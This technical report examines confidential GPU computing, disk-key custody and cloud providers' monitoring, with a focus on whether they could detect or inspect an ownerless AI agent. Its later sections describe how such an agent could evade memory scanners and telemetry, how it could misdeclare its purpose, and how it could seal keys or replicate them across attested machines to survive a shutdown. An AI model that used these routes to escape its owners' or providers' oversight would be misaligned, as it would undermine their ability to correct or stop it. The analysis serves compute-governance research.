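Confidential computing now supports multi-GPU work, though some policy papers from 2026 still say it doesn't. Their claim probably reflects the August 2025 release notes, in which NVIDIA limited Blackwell to one GPU per virtual machine and called the limit temporary. Even then the claim was wrong for Hopper, because the same notes list Protected PCIe as supported. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the Blackwell B200 for single-GPU and multi-GPU use, and a draft of NVIDIA's *Release Notes* adds the B300. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reports running eight B200s with full NVLink encryption.

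The most detailed outside test is by Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*. Both work for Phala, a company that sells hosting on confidential GPUs. On a server with eight B300s, they ran a confidential virtual machine with two GPUs that exchanged data over NVLink at 510 GB/s. They also ran two such machines side by side, and each could see only its own pair of GPUs. Four-GPU machines started correctly, but a software problem kept Yin and Wang from running a computing job on one, and another bug blocked their test of all eight GPUs. The evidence for eight-GPU support therefore comes mostly from NVIDIA's own statements and the forum report.

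They also found that tenants sharing a B300 server can't verify how its NVLink switches are divided between them. A program on the host called Fabric Manager does this, and a tenant can attest its GPUs but not the program or the routes it has set. The tenant has to trust the provider for both, unless it has only one GPU.

Sharing a server's GPUs among customers also isn't always possible. In NVIDIA's reference design for containers (packaged applications), all the GPUs in a server must be assigned to one confidential virtual machine. A provider that follows this design can't rent out the GPUs in an eight-GPU server separately, so it can't easily serve a customer who needs only one.

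| Hardware | GPUs per confidential machine | Traffic to the main processor | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| H100, H200 with Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| B200, B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to 72, as announced | Encrypted, as announced | Encrypted, as announced |

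All the designs that tenants commonly use today rely on bounce buffers, which slow transfers because software has to encrypt the data and copy it into shared memory. Two newer standards are meant to remove this step. TDISP lets a virtual machine verify a device and then give it access to the machine's private memory, and IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware at each end. The GPU can then read and write the machine's memory directly. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this. Blackwell GPUs do, but Yin and Wang wrote in May 2026 that the feature had not yet reached the mainstream software that operators install.

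NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain spanning 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA announced the system in January 2026, and partners were due to start selling it in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). If it works as announced, a tenant could run even very large models without the provider being able to read them.

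### The cost in speed

NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, advertises confidential inference at "up to 98%" of normal speed, based on its own test. It ran Qwen3.5-397B on B300s in a virtual machine with Intel's TDX, with confidential mode on and off, and varied prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256. NVIDIA reports throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98% of normal speed, and the average loss was about 3.9%. The serving software included changes NVIDIA had made to reduce the overhead of confidential mode, so a tenant with an older version may do worse.

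Yin and Wang found a much wider range on B300s, also with TDX:

| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (trillion operations per second) | 1,573.7 | 1,569.8 | −0.2% |
| Copying data to the GPU, one program (GB/s) | 55.5 | 11.3 | −80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B under light load (tokens per second) | 1,193 | 1,180 | −1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (tokens per second) | 3,302 | 2,873 | −13.0% |
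| Gemma-4-26B (tokens per second) | 5,583 | 4,040 | −27.6% |
| Wait for a reply after restoring saved context (milliseconds) | 405 | 935 | +131% |

The GPU calculates at almost full speed because its own memory isn't encrypted. The slowdown comes from moving data in and out. Yin and Wang estimate that each transfer to the GPU takes about 330 microseconds to set up, regardless of its size. Transfers that would normally overlap also have to run one after another.

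In one test with Qwen3.6-27B, the serving program made 1,138 small transfers of a particular kind. Each took 1,389 microseconds in confidential mode and 32 in normal mode. The extra time adds up to about 1.54 seconds, nearly all of the run's 1.56-second slowdown. In a related test, changing a single setting in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, recovered 57% of the lost throughput. The change switched off a feature that tries to overlap transfers.

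The paper's abstract also mentions a "34x model-load slowdown", which compares two ways of loading GPT-OSS-120B, both with confidential mode on. The default loader took 287 seconds and the paper's own loader took 8.4. The comparison shows how poorly suited ordinary software can be to confidential mode, but not how much longer loading takes in that mode than on an unprotected machine.

Most of the B300 results come from single runs, so small differences mean little. Phala has a commercial interest in showing that confidential GPUs are practical, but it reported larger losses than NVIDIA did. The two tests used different models and software, and both results are probably accurate for their own setups. A well-tuned service loses a few percent of its throughput, but the loss can reach a quarter or more if the service is poorly tuned.

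The overhead probably wouldn't deter an AI system that wanted to hide, though the system might notice it. Yin and Wang's worst result for the model GLM-4.7-Flash was a 2.4-fold slowdown, with one request running at a time. A lone agent that waits for each answer before its next step might use a GPU in a similar way. It could often reduce the slowdown by changing its software, and an agent that spends most of its time waiting for websites might hardly be affected.

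### Where tenants can get it

Microsoft's Azure rents out confidential machines with a single H100, and Google Cloud offers the H100 with Intel's TDX. Smaller companies such as Phala also rent out confidential H100 machines. At the same hourly price, a 7.5% loss of throughput makes each answer about 8% more expensive, and a 27.6% loss about 38%. Any surcharge on the hourly price adds to this.

Many AI chips don't support confidential computing. NVIDIA's A100, from the generation before Hopper, lacks it. So does the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, according to a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. NVIDIA's mode doesn't extend to other companies' accelerators, such as Google's TPUs. The server also needs a suitable AMD or Intel processor and the right settings.

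An AI system that pays for its own computing can look for a provider that offers all these protections, but one that spreads by breaking into other people's machines has to use whatever hardware it finds. On an older GPU, the machine's operator could still read the model from the GPU's memory.

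## Encryption keys the provider does not hold

Memory encryption does not cover a machine's disk, where an AI system would keep its model, instructions and logs between restarts. *Full disk encryption for Confidential Computing guests*, a talk summary from the open-source software conference FOSDEM, warns that SEV-SNP and TDX do not protect stored data by default. Cloud providers routinely encrypt disks anyway, but this stops the provider from reading them only if the provider cannot get the key.

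### Two keys for each disk

Large providers normally use two layers of keys. A data key D encrypts the disk's contents, and a root key R encrypts the data key. The storage system keeps both results together:

E_D(contents) and E_R(D)

In what AWS calls envelope encryption, a data key encrypts the disk and a root key encrypts the data key. The root key usually stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts on request without releasing the key. Sending the HSM only the short data key is much faster than sending it a whole disk.

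Anyone who wants to read the disk needs D. They can ask whoever controls R to decrypt D, or take D from a system that is already using the disk. Most options that providers sell affect only who controls R.

The provider can usually access a disk's data key because its own equipment encrypts the disk. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, when a tenant attaches a disk to a virtual machine, AWS's key service decrypts the data key and sends it to the service that runs the machine. The server's Nitro hardware then uses the key to encrypt and decrypt everything that passes between the machine and the disk, and keeps it in memory until the tenant detaches the disk. Another AWS page places the key in the hypervisor's memory, which is also on the provider's side.

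### The ladder of key custody

With a provider-managed key, the provider creates the root key and decides how to use it. AWS says it designed its key service so that nobody, including its own employees, can extract a root key. That protects against an employee stealing the key, but AWS's systems can still use the HSM to decrypt a data key, as they do whenever a machine with an encrypted disk starts.

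A "customer-managed key" stays in the provider's HSM, and the provider's software enforces the customer's rules for using it. The customer chooses which accounts may use the key, sees each use in a log and can disable it. On ordinary Azure disks, Microsoft's storage service calls the key vault to decrypt the data key. AWS deletes a customer-managed key only after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days.

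Customers can also generate a key themselves and import a copy. They can then delete the provider's copy immediately or set an expiry date for it, and import the key again later. Until the copy is deleted or expires, the provider can use it like any other key.

In Google's more restrictive version, now deprecated, the customer sends the key with each request and Google doesn't store it permanently. But Google Cloud's *Customer-supplied encryption keys* shows that the working disk keys stay in the memory of the hypervisor and of Google's management software until the machine stops. Staff can access that memory only in exceptional cases, such as during an incident, and Google either disables memory dumps or scans them for keys. These are sensible precautions against a curious employee, but Google as a company still has the keys while the machine is running.

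An external key manager keeps the root key on a system outside the provider's cloud. Google sells this option as Cloud External Key Manager and AWS as External Key Store. At AWS, the key service first encrypts the data key with a key P of its own. It sends the result to the customer's key manager, which encrypts it again with the external key X:

E_X(E_P(D))

According to AWS's *External key stores*, neither AWS's key service nor the holder of the external key can alone decrypt a data key encrypted using an external key store. The external key never leaves the customer's system, so the provider must send that system a request each time it needs a data key decrypted. On Google Cloud, each request can include a code for its reason, and the customer can refuse requests based on that reason.

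External keys make the customer responsible for keeping the key manager running. AWS retries a slow request once and gives up if the two attempts together take over 500 milliseconds. If the manager is offline, a virtual machine that needs one of its keys won't start. AWS advises most customers against external keys, saying that the added risk of outages outweighs the security benefit.

In the last arrangement, attested key release, a key server hands over the disk key only to a machine whose attestation passes its policy.

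| Key arrangement | Who can decrypt the disk, and when | Who could comply with an order to decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | The provider, at any time | The provider |
| Customer-managed | The provider's systems, until the provider deletes the key at the customer's request | The provider or the customer |
| Imported | The provider's systems, until the copy expires or the customer deletes it | The provider until then, the customer afterwards |
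| External manager | The provider alone while the disk is in use, otherwise only with the key manager's help | The provider while the disk is in use, otherwise whoever runs the key manager |
| Attested key release | The protected machine after a successful check, or anyone to whom the key server's operator gives the key | Whoever runs the key server |

The last column covers only technical ability, because the law on such demands differs between countries. The customer also doesn't always run the key manager. Google offers a version in which a partner company creates and manages the external keys, and that company could receive the order.

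### Why one kind of encryption is not enough

An external key protects a disk only while the disk is not in use. Once the machine starts, the provider's equipment has the data key, and the tenant's programs load decrypted files into memory. Without confidential computing, the provider can read both the key and the files.

The customer can't easily undo this by withdrawing the key. Switching off the software that connects AWS to the external key manager, which AWS calls "effectively a kill switch", blocks only new requests. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes a customer who disables a root key while a machine is running. The machine and its disk keep working because they use the data key, but if the disk is detached, it can't be attached again. Some other AWS services keep data keys for between five minutes and 24 hours.

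A tenant can hide the data key from the storage system by encrypting the disk inside the virtual machine, for example with LUKS, the standard disk encryption on Linux. On an ordinary machine, the provider can still copy the LUKS key from memory.

Confidential virtual machines have the opposite weakness. The provider cannot read their memory, but whatever they write to disk leaves through shared memory pages. If only the provider's storage system encrypts that data, the provider can decrypt it. Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration* says Google can access neither the memory keys nor the disk keys of its confidential machines. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own account of customer-supplied keys, according to which the hypervisor holds working disk keys in its memory. The claim may be true only of the root keys. Google also offers a Confidential mode that adds hardware-based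 encryption to one type of disk, but only for a single family of machines.

On Azure, full encryption of a confidential machine's system disk is optional. Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* says that this encryption ties the disk key to the machine and keeps it from the hypervisor. The encryption doesn't automatically cover the temporary disk, where the operating system may put its page file, which holds data that doesn't fit in memory. Unless the tenant turns on another option, the host may be able to read that disk, including any prompt or password moved there from encrypted memory.

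### From boot to unlocked disk

Attested key release closes both gaps by decrypting the disk inside the confidential machine and giving the key to nobody else on the server. The tenant first encrypts the disk's main partition with LUKS, stores the passphrase on a key server and writes a policy for releasing it. A typical start, based on the procedure in a presentation at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022), then looks like this:

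1. The hypervisor loads the boot firmware, the operating system's kernel and a small startup program. The chip's measurement covers the firmware and hashes of the other two.
2. The startup program contacts the key server and sends it an attestation report signed by the chip.
3. The key server checks the report against its policy. If the machine has a confidential GPU, the policy can require a valid report from the GPU as well.
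4. The key server sends the passphrase, encrypted so that only this machine can read it.
5. The startup program decrypts the passphrase in protected memory and passes it to LUKS, which unlocks the disk.
6. The operating system finishes starting from the unlocked disk.

The provider carries all these messages but can't read the passphrase. If it changes the startup program to steal the passphrase, the measurement changes and the key server refuses to release it. This works only if the measurement covers everything that runs before the disk is unlocked. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Securely booting confidential VMs with encrypting disk* (2022) warns that unlocking the disk late in the boot leaves more stages where code that steals the passphrase could be hidden. Late unlocking also makes updates harder, because a new kernel changes the measurement and the policy has to accept the new value.

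The tenant also has to get an encrypted disk without showing the key to the host. In a design presented at the Linux conference All Systems Go! (2026), the machine encrypts its own disk at first boot with a random key, stores that key on the key server, and requests it at later boots.

The same method can protect a model separately from the disk. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a company delivering an encrypted model to hardware it doesn't control. The key server releases the model's key after checking both the processor and the GPU, and the model is decrypted only in protected memory. The tenant may not be able to read the model either, in which case an investigator would have to ask the company that owns it.

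Whoever runs the key server can defeat these protections. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the design doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator. Some tenants let their cloud provider run the server. In a Microsoft walkthrough, one Microsoft service checks the machine's report and issues a token valid for eight hours, and another holds the key and releases it to a machine that presents the token. The sample policy requires a genuine SEV-SNP processor and a machine that meets Azure's standard for confidential machines, but it doesn't specify any of the tenant's software. A separate permission limits which machine may request the key. The policy is also marked as changeable.

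This setup should stop a rogue administrator on the host. A tenant who distrusts Microsoft itself would need to keep the keys elsewhere. Google Cloud has worked with Thales and other partners on a system in which an external key manager helps encrypt the data so that only a confidential virtual machine can decrypt it.

### The snapshot example

Suppose a provider receives complaints that a rented machine is sending phishing messages. Before shutting it down, the provider copies the disk and the memory. The disk holds a language model, a file of instructions and a log of past messages. The memory holds the prompt the model is working on and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Assume the provider is willing to modify its own systems to get any key they contain, and that the chips and the disk encryption have no flaws.

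| Machine and disk key | Memory | Disk, copied while the machine runs | Disk, copied only after it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, provider-managed | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Ordinary, customer-managed or imported | Readable | Readable | Readable unless the key has been deleted |
| Ordinary, external manager | Readable | Readable | Unreadable without the key manager |
| Ordinary, tenant's own LUKS encryption | Readable | Readable with the key from memory | Unreadable without the passphrase |
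| Confidential, provider-managed | Unreadable | Readable | Readable |
| Confidential, external manager only | Unreadable | Readable | Unreadable without the key manager |
| Confidential, attested key release | Unreadable | Unreadable without the key server | Unreadable without the key server |
| Confidential, sealed key with no other copy | Unreadable | Unreadable | Unreadable, possibly for good |

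On the ordinary machines, an investigator who acts before the shutdown gets everything, including the wallet key. Timing matters most with an external key manager, because stopping the machine removes the working data key from the provider's hardware, and the provider must then request it from the suspect's own key manager. The provider's normal snapshot feature doesn't solve this, because AWS also encrypts snapshots of an encrypted disk.

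If the provider manages the disk encryption key for a confidential machine, the provider can still read the model, the instructions and the log. These might be enough to establish what the system is, even though the current prompt and the wallet key stay hidden. A tenant could easily end up with this setup by selecting a confidential machine without changing how the disk is encrypted.

Under attested key release, the provider has only encrypted data and a few boot files. CCZoo's *Attested Boot with encrypted Intel TDVM OS Image*, an Intel TDX example, encrypts the main partition and uses a program that runs during boot to fetch the key. That program needs the key server's address, so the unencrypted boot files may well contain it. If a person or company runs the server, an investigator can contact them, and with their help the provider could decrypt its copy of the disk, but not its copy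 of the memory.

The provider could also start a second machine from the copied disk. If it used the original boot files, the second machine might pass attestation and receive the key, but the provider couldn't read that machine either.

### Sealed keys

A tenant can also do without an outside key holder by using a sealed key. Software inside the protected machine generates a random key, encrypts the disk with it and never gives anyone a copy. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes agents that would hold their keys this way. Because nobody else has the key, whether the disk can be read after the machine stops depends on where the machine kept the key.

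If the key exists only in encrypted memory, a shutdown or crash erases it and makes the data permanently unreadable. Some tenants may want this. Ubuntu offers confidential machines on Azure with a temporary system disk and a virtual TPM that saves nothing. A TPM is a security component that stores keys and records what software a computer has booted, and a virtual TPM does this in software.

A virtual TPM that saves its state can carry a key across restarts. Red Hat (2025) describes a tool that encrypts a machine's disk and seals the key to one virtual TPM on Azure. Azure keeps the TPM's state in a small separate volume, and a tenant who loses that volume loses access to the disk. The provider can't read the sealed key, but it can destroy the key by deleting the volume.

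The key must also be tied to the software allowed to use it. Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) considers a host that swaps the system disk for one with the host's own operating system, which would have the same access to the virtual TPM as the tenant's did. A TPM can refuse to release a key unless the recorded boot measurements match, which should stop the swapped system from getting the key just by requesting it. Hosts can also tamper with the encrypted disk. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reports a flaw that a host with write access could exploit. Updates are available, and the company knew of no real attacks.

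The firmware in AMD's chips can also derive a key from a secret in the chip and the virtual machine's measurement, so the same software on the same chip can recreate the key after a restart. This ties the data to one physical server, and the tenant cannot control whether the provider keeps that server in service.

Sealing a key removes the owner's main way to lock a system out of its own data. If the key is held by an external manager or an attested key server, the owner can withdraw it, and the system cannot read its disk after the next restart. Neither the owner nor a court can withdraw a sealed key, because no person holds it. The provider can still turn off the machine, which permanently ends that copy of the system if the key was only in memory.

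To survive a shutdown, an ownerless AI workload would first have to copy its key to another machine. Like a key server, it could check the second machine's attestation and then send the key over an encrypted connection. A group of such machines could preserve the key without any person holding it, and defenders would have to stop all of them before one still running started a replacement.

If the key is in a virtual TPM with saved state, the provider can also stop the machine, keep the disk and the TPM's volume, and later restart the system on a server with no network connection. The restarted system could unlock its disk and run, but the investigator still couldn't read it.

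## What the provider loses sight of and what it still sees

If a tenant encrypts the machine's memory, uses a GPU the host can't access and keeps the disk key away from the provider, the provider can't read the machine's contents. How much visibility the provider loses depends on how much it was reading before. The best-documented example of routine reading is a Google service that scans the memory of running machines.

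### Google's memory scanner

VM Threat Detection looks for malicious software in virtual machines from outside, through Google's hypervisor. It is a commercial descendant of Livewire, a 2003 prototype that detected intrusions the same way. According to Google Cloud, the service scans a machine's memory as soon as the customer creates the machine and every 30 minutes after that. The machine keeps running during the scan and needs no extra software or network connection.

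One of its targets is cryptocurrency miners, programs that earn money by doing huge numbers of calculations, often on computers that someone has broken into. The scanner collects several signals:

- the names of running applications
- how much processor time each one uses
- hashes of pages of memory
- the processor's performance counters
- information about the machine code that has run

To recognise a miner, it then compares the memory hashes with those of known mining programs. It also searches for patterns typical of miners, such as numerical constants that mining calculations need, so it can detect a program even if its author has changed the rest of the code.

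The scanner also looks for rootkits, which hide an intruder by altering the kernel, the core of the operating system. It identifies the machine's operating system, then compares hashes of the kernel's code and fixed data with those expected for that version. It also checks parts of the kernel that rootkits tend to alter. For example, it looks for processes that are waiting to run but are missing from the kernel's process list, which suggests something is hiding them.

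In a separate scan, at least once a day, the service temporarily copies a machine's disk and compares the programs on it with signatures of known malware. It reads only three common disk formats and doesn't support disks encrypted with customer-managed or customer-supplied keys. With a customer-managed key, Google's systems can still decrypt the disk whenever the machine uses it, so this limit probably comes from how Google built the scanner, not from the encryption itself. A customer who switches to either kind of key loses the disk scan, even on an ordinary machine.

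The miner and malware scans depend on knowing in advance what to look for. A similar scanner could probably recognise an unaltered copy of an openly downloadable language model, since anyone can compute the hashes of its weights. Tenants could easily evade such a scanner, because further training or storing the weights at lower precision changes the hashes. The scanner would also miss most of a running model's weights, because it reads the virtual machine's memory and the weights sit mainly in the GPU's memory. Even a correct match would show only that the tenant was running a model that many other people use.

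### Who switches the scanner on

Google built the service for customers who want protection from intruders. During the preview, customers on the Premium tier of Google's security product had to opt in, according to Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*. Cimpanu's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability* reported that Google left it off by default to avoid false alarms. It now starts automatically for Premium-tier organisations, which can turn it off. The findings appear in the customer's security console.

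Google's main evidence of need was that 86% of compromised cloud machines were mining cryptocurrency. Cimpanu gives the sample size as 50, so that is 43 machines. All of them belonged to customers whose security had failed and who would presumably have wanted to know about it.

The same would be true of a company whose server had been taken over by an AI system. But an AI system that rents a machine through its own account is the customer, so it could decline the Premium tier, turn off the scanner or ignore the warnings.

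The scanner doesn't cover confidential virtual machines. At launch, Peacock presented this as a promise to customers that "we never process memory in VMTD from Confidential nodes". Google Cloud now says that the encryption prevents the scan. An intruder who breaks into an ordinary machine can't convert it into a confidential one, but one who steals the account's password may be able to create new confidential machines that the scanner can't read. The account's legitimate owner can still install security software inside its confidential machines, but an intruder on the same machine could try to disable it. Scanning from the hypervisor was meant to avoid that weakness.

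### GPU telemetry

Providers can also monitor a GPU through telemetry, without reading the data on it. Telemetry is a stream of measurements, such as how busy the chip's cores are and how quickly data moves through its memory. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports, based on six interviews held between October 2023 and February 2024, that commercial providers often use such telemetry to understand customers' workloads and improve their own services.

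*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to monitor and control AI chips, lists counters on the H100 for mathematical operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and traffic to other chips. Ansari cautions that chip designers made such counters for debugging, not to resist falsification.

The provider may not have direct access to the GPU's monitoring figures. When a tenant has a whole GPU, NVIDIA's driver normally runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, and the usual monitoring tools work through that driver. The provider then needs the tenant's cooperation or a separate connection, such as the server's management controller. Confidential mode limits that controller to anonymous health information and turns off the performance counters.

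### How often providers look inside

Public evidence suggests that cloud providers rarely examine what their tenants are running unless something prompts them. In *Compute Monitoring*, a legal analysis in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) finds that the leading providers monitor resource use for performance and security, but finds "no public indication" that they examine the models customers train. This is weak evidence, since a provider that examined them would have little reason to advertise it, but it agrees with the interviews in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

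The contracts give providers broad powers to investigate tenants but narrower powers to read their data. The AWS (2021) acceptable use policy bans illegal activity, spam and attacks on other computers. Under it, the company "may investigate any suspected violation" and may remove or disable any content or resource that breaks the rules. But Lu reports that Amazon promises not to access or use customers' content without their consent, except where the law requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and hands data over only in response to valid legal demands. Google's terms are less explicit, letting it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services but binding it to security measures that include encryption.

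A provider might argue that a customer who accepts a policy allowing investigations has consented to a search. Lu thinks this would depend on how clear and specific the terms were. A provider can often investigate without reading the customer's data, by checking its own records and asking the customer for an explanation. AWS's policy obliges customers to cooperate in fixing violations, so never answering is itself a violation.

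Outside complaints prompt much of this work. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* describes a team that takes reports from the public and updates the person who complained on the case's progress without identifying the customer. The company holds customers responsible for what they host. When AWS was enlarging that team, ITPro's *AWS to expand Trust and Safety team amid fight against harmful content* reported that the team would not focus on scanning content already on AWS's servers. That report is older and describes plans, so it doesn't establish what AWS does today.

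US law also treats voluntary searches differently from compulsory ones. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a private company that searches on the government's behalf can count as its agent. Lu compares cloud monitoring with scanning for child sexual abuse material. Several federal appeals courts have held that companies that choose to scan for this material are not government agents, even though the law requires them to report what they find. A cloud provider enforcing its own rules could make a similar argument, but it would be harder to make if a new law required the provider to read customers' data in ways it never had before. Courts have yet to decide how this applies to encrypted workloads in the cloud.

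### An investigation without reading the contents

Microsoft's review of its work for Israel's defence ministry shows what a provider can learn from its own records. Microsoft began the review in August 2025, after *The Guardian* reported that the ministry was using Microsoft's cloud in the mass surveillance of Palestinians. The company said that it does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. It relied instead on business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

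These records, which included information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, supported parts of the newspaper's account. Microsoft then cut off the ministry's access to some services. According to CTech, an outside law firm and a technical consultancy carried out the review and finished it with the factual conclusions unchanged.

Encrypting the ministry's machines would not have hidden any of the records that Microsoft used. But Microsoft already had a specific allegation from journalists, and it knew the identity of the customer, a large one that had corresponded with its employees. A tenant that signs up on a website and rents one GPU leaves far fewer such records. The case is good evidence that metadata can help confirm an existing suspicion, but it provides little evidence about whether metadata could have raised that suspicion.

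### Channel by channel

The table below compares what a provider can learn from an ordinary machine, a confidential one, and a confidential one with customer-held keys. In the last column, the tenant encrypts the disk inside the machine and the key never reaches the provider's equipment, so using an external key manager alone is not enough. The table assumes the encryption works as designed.

| Channel | Ordinary machine | Confidential machine | Confidential machine with customer-held keys |
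|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Readable | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| Disk | Readable if the provider can get the key, including from memory | Readable if only the provider's storage system encrypts it | Unreadable, except for boot files |
| Processes | Names, code and processor use, worked out from memory | Total processor use only | Total processor use only |
| GPU counters | Chip activity, where the provider can collect it | Performance counters off, anonymous health data only | Performance counters off, anonymous health data only |
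| Network | Addresses, times and volumes, plus contents if unencrypted or if the keys are in memory | Addresses, times and volumes, plus contents if unencrypted | Addresses, times and volumes, plus contents if unencrypted |
| Power | The server's power draw | The server's power draw | The server's power draw |
| Hardware and hours | Full record | Full record | Full record |
| Account and payment | Whatever the customer supplied | Whatever the customer supplied | Whatever the customer supplied |

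Customer-held keys change only the disk row, but that row can decide whether the provider is able to identify the system.

What the network row shows depends partly on the tenant's choices. Web connections are usually encrypted, but the provider can still see the address at the other end. A tenant can hide those addresses by sending all its traffic through a relay, such as a virtual private network. The provider would then see the relay as the only destination, along with the timing and volume of the traffic.

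### What metadata can establish

The remaining metadata can help answer two questions about a workload: how much computing it used and roughly what kind of work it was. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls the first of these "compute accounting". The simplest method uses the bill:

C = n × p × u × t

C is the number of operations, n the number of chips, p each chip's peak speed in operations per second, u the share of that peak the chips are assumed to reach, and t the rental time in seconds. The method works the same way on a confidential machine, because the provider knows which chips the tenant rented and for how long.

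An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on the kind of numbers AI models use. If a tenant rents one for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and runs it at 34% of its peak, the total is about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, over 100,000 times the tenant's total. Reaching that threshold would take tens of thousands of H100s running for about three months.

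Rules designed around such thresholds would therefore miss a small AI agent. The provider can still infer from the bill an upper limit on what a tenant can do with its rented hardware. A tenant renting one GPU can't run hundreds of separate copies of a very large model on it, although it could call a model hosted elsewhere.

Identifying the kind of work is harder, although training a frontier model is relatively easy to recognise. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicted that such a run in 2024 would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the outside world. An agent that uses a finished model might instead run on one or two chips, work in bursts and exchange data with many websites, but an ordinary customer-service chatbot might do the same.

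Researchers have trained software to classify workloads. One widely cited data set, from MIT's Supercloud computing system, contains measurements from over 3,000 jobs run on AI chips and similar hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that classifiers trained on it reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Studies of other high-performance computing jobs reached similar accuracy, some using only power draw, which memory encryption doesn't hide.

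Ansari takes the 95% figure from that paper but describes it as accuracy in identifying AI training, which is a different claim. A classifier that can distinguish between types of AI model may not be able to distinguish training from everything else running in a busy data centre, and neither ability would imply that it can recognise an autonomous agent.

The figure also comes from favourable conditions. The researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, so the software and data were more uniform than what a commercial provider would encounter. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

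The problem is worse when the target is rare. Suppose a provider rents out 10,000 GPU machines and ten of them run ownerless AI systems. Assume, generously, that a classifier could recognise such systems with a 5% error rate for both kinds of machine. It would catch nine or ten of the ownerless systems but also flag about 500 legitimate tenants' machines. Fewer than one in 50 of the flagged machines would be running an ownerless system.

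### Which signals survive encryption

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how ready they are for use. He considers metadata and billing records ready now, though each provider sees only its own customers. He says workload classification is also ready when customers cooperate, but versions that can withstand deliberate evasion still need engineering work. When he wrote in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested the classifiers' accuracy on workloads designed to fool them. Their accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers.

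Some of the proposed signals would disappear on a confidential GPU. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study in which the research organisation RAND suggested measuring what share of a chip's instructions are multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Neural networks consist largely of such operations, so a high share suggests an AI workload. But confidential mode turns off the counters that a provider could use to calculate the share. The signal would also do little to distinguish training a model from using it, since both rely heavily on these operations.

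The provider can still see power draw, but it is an imprecise signal. Ansari notes that power alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations, and that no published study has measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Scale also makes detection difficult. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. One H100 running constantly at its maximum of about 700 watts uses under 17 kWh a day, which wouldn't stand out in a data centre full of GPUs.

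Newer work has begun to examine deliberate evasion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Tajdari, 2026) uses five rounds of adversarial testing to examine whether basic GPU measurements can reveal disguised training. The measurements come from NVIDIA's standard monitoring library and don't include the model or its data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* considers customers who split a large job into smaller ones to avoid regulation, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. It concludes that providers could probably detect this, but warns that future changes in AI workloads could undermine the method.

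Most of this research focuses on detecting the secret training of large models, which is a practical target because training uses so much hardware. An ownerless agent doesn't need to train a model, since it can download a finished one and run it on hardware that thousands of other customers also rent. Success at detecting hidden training is therefore only limited evidence that such an agent could be detected.

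### A tenant with one confidential GPU

For example, a provider could see a tenant's confidential machine with an H100 download about 60 GiB from a website that hosts AI models on its first day, which is close to the size of GPT-OSS-120B. Over the next month, the provider could see the power draw rise and fall as the GPU works in short bursts, day and night. It could also see the machine exchange small amounts of encrypted data with email services, freelance job sites and a cryptocurrency exchange, and see that someone pays the bill on time from a prepaid balance.

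The provider could reasonably guess that the tenant is running a language model that acts on the web, and even which model it is. These guesses would be weaker if the tenant used a relay, or if the model arrived on an encrypted disk instead of from a recognisable website.

The same records would fit either a fraud gang or a small company that had set up an automated assistant to handle its sales. The provider can't read the instructions that would show what the system is meant to do, and it can't tell from the network traffic whether anyone checks the results.

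The provider could ask tenants to declare what they intend to run. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes this for customers of large clusters, so that providers can compare the declaration with the metadata and look more closely at any mismatch. Applied to a small tenant, this would catch someone who claimed to be running weather simulations while the machine was sending emails. It would be less useful against a capable AI agent, which could plausibly declare itself a sales assistant and then produce metadata that fit the claim.

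### The power to shut down

The provider can stop a workload without understanding it. NVIDIA states in its threat model for confidential AI that the hardware operator can still turn the machine off, block its network or refuse to launch it.

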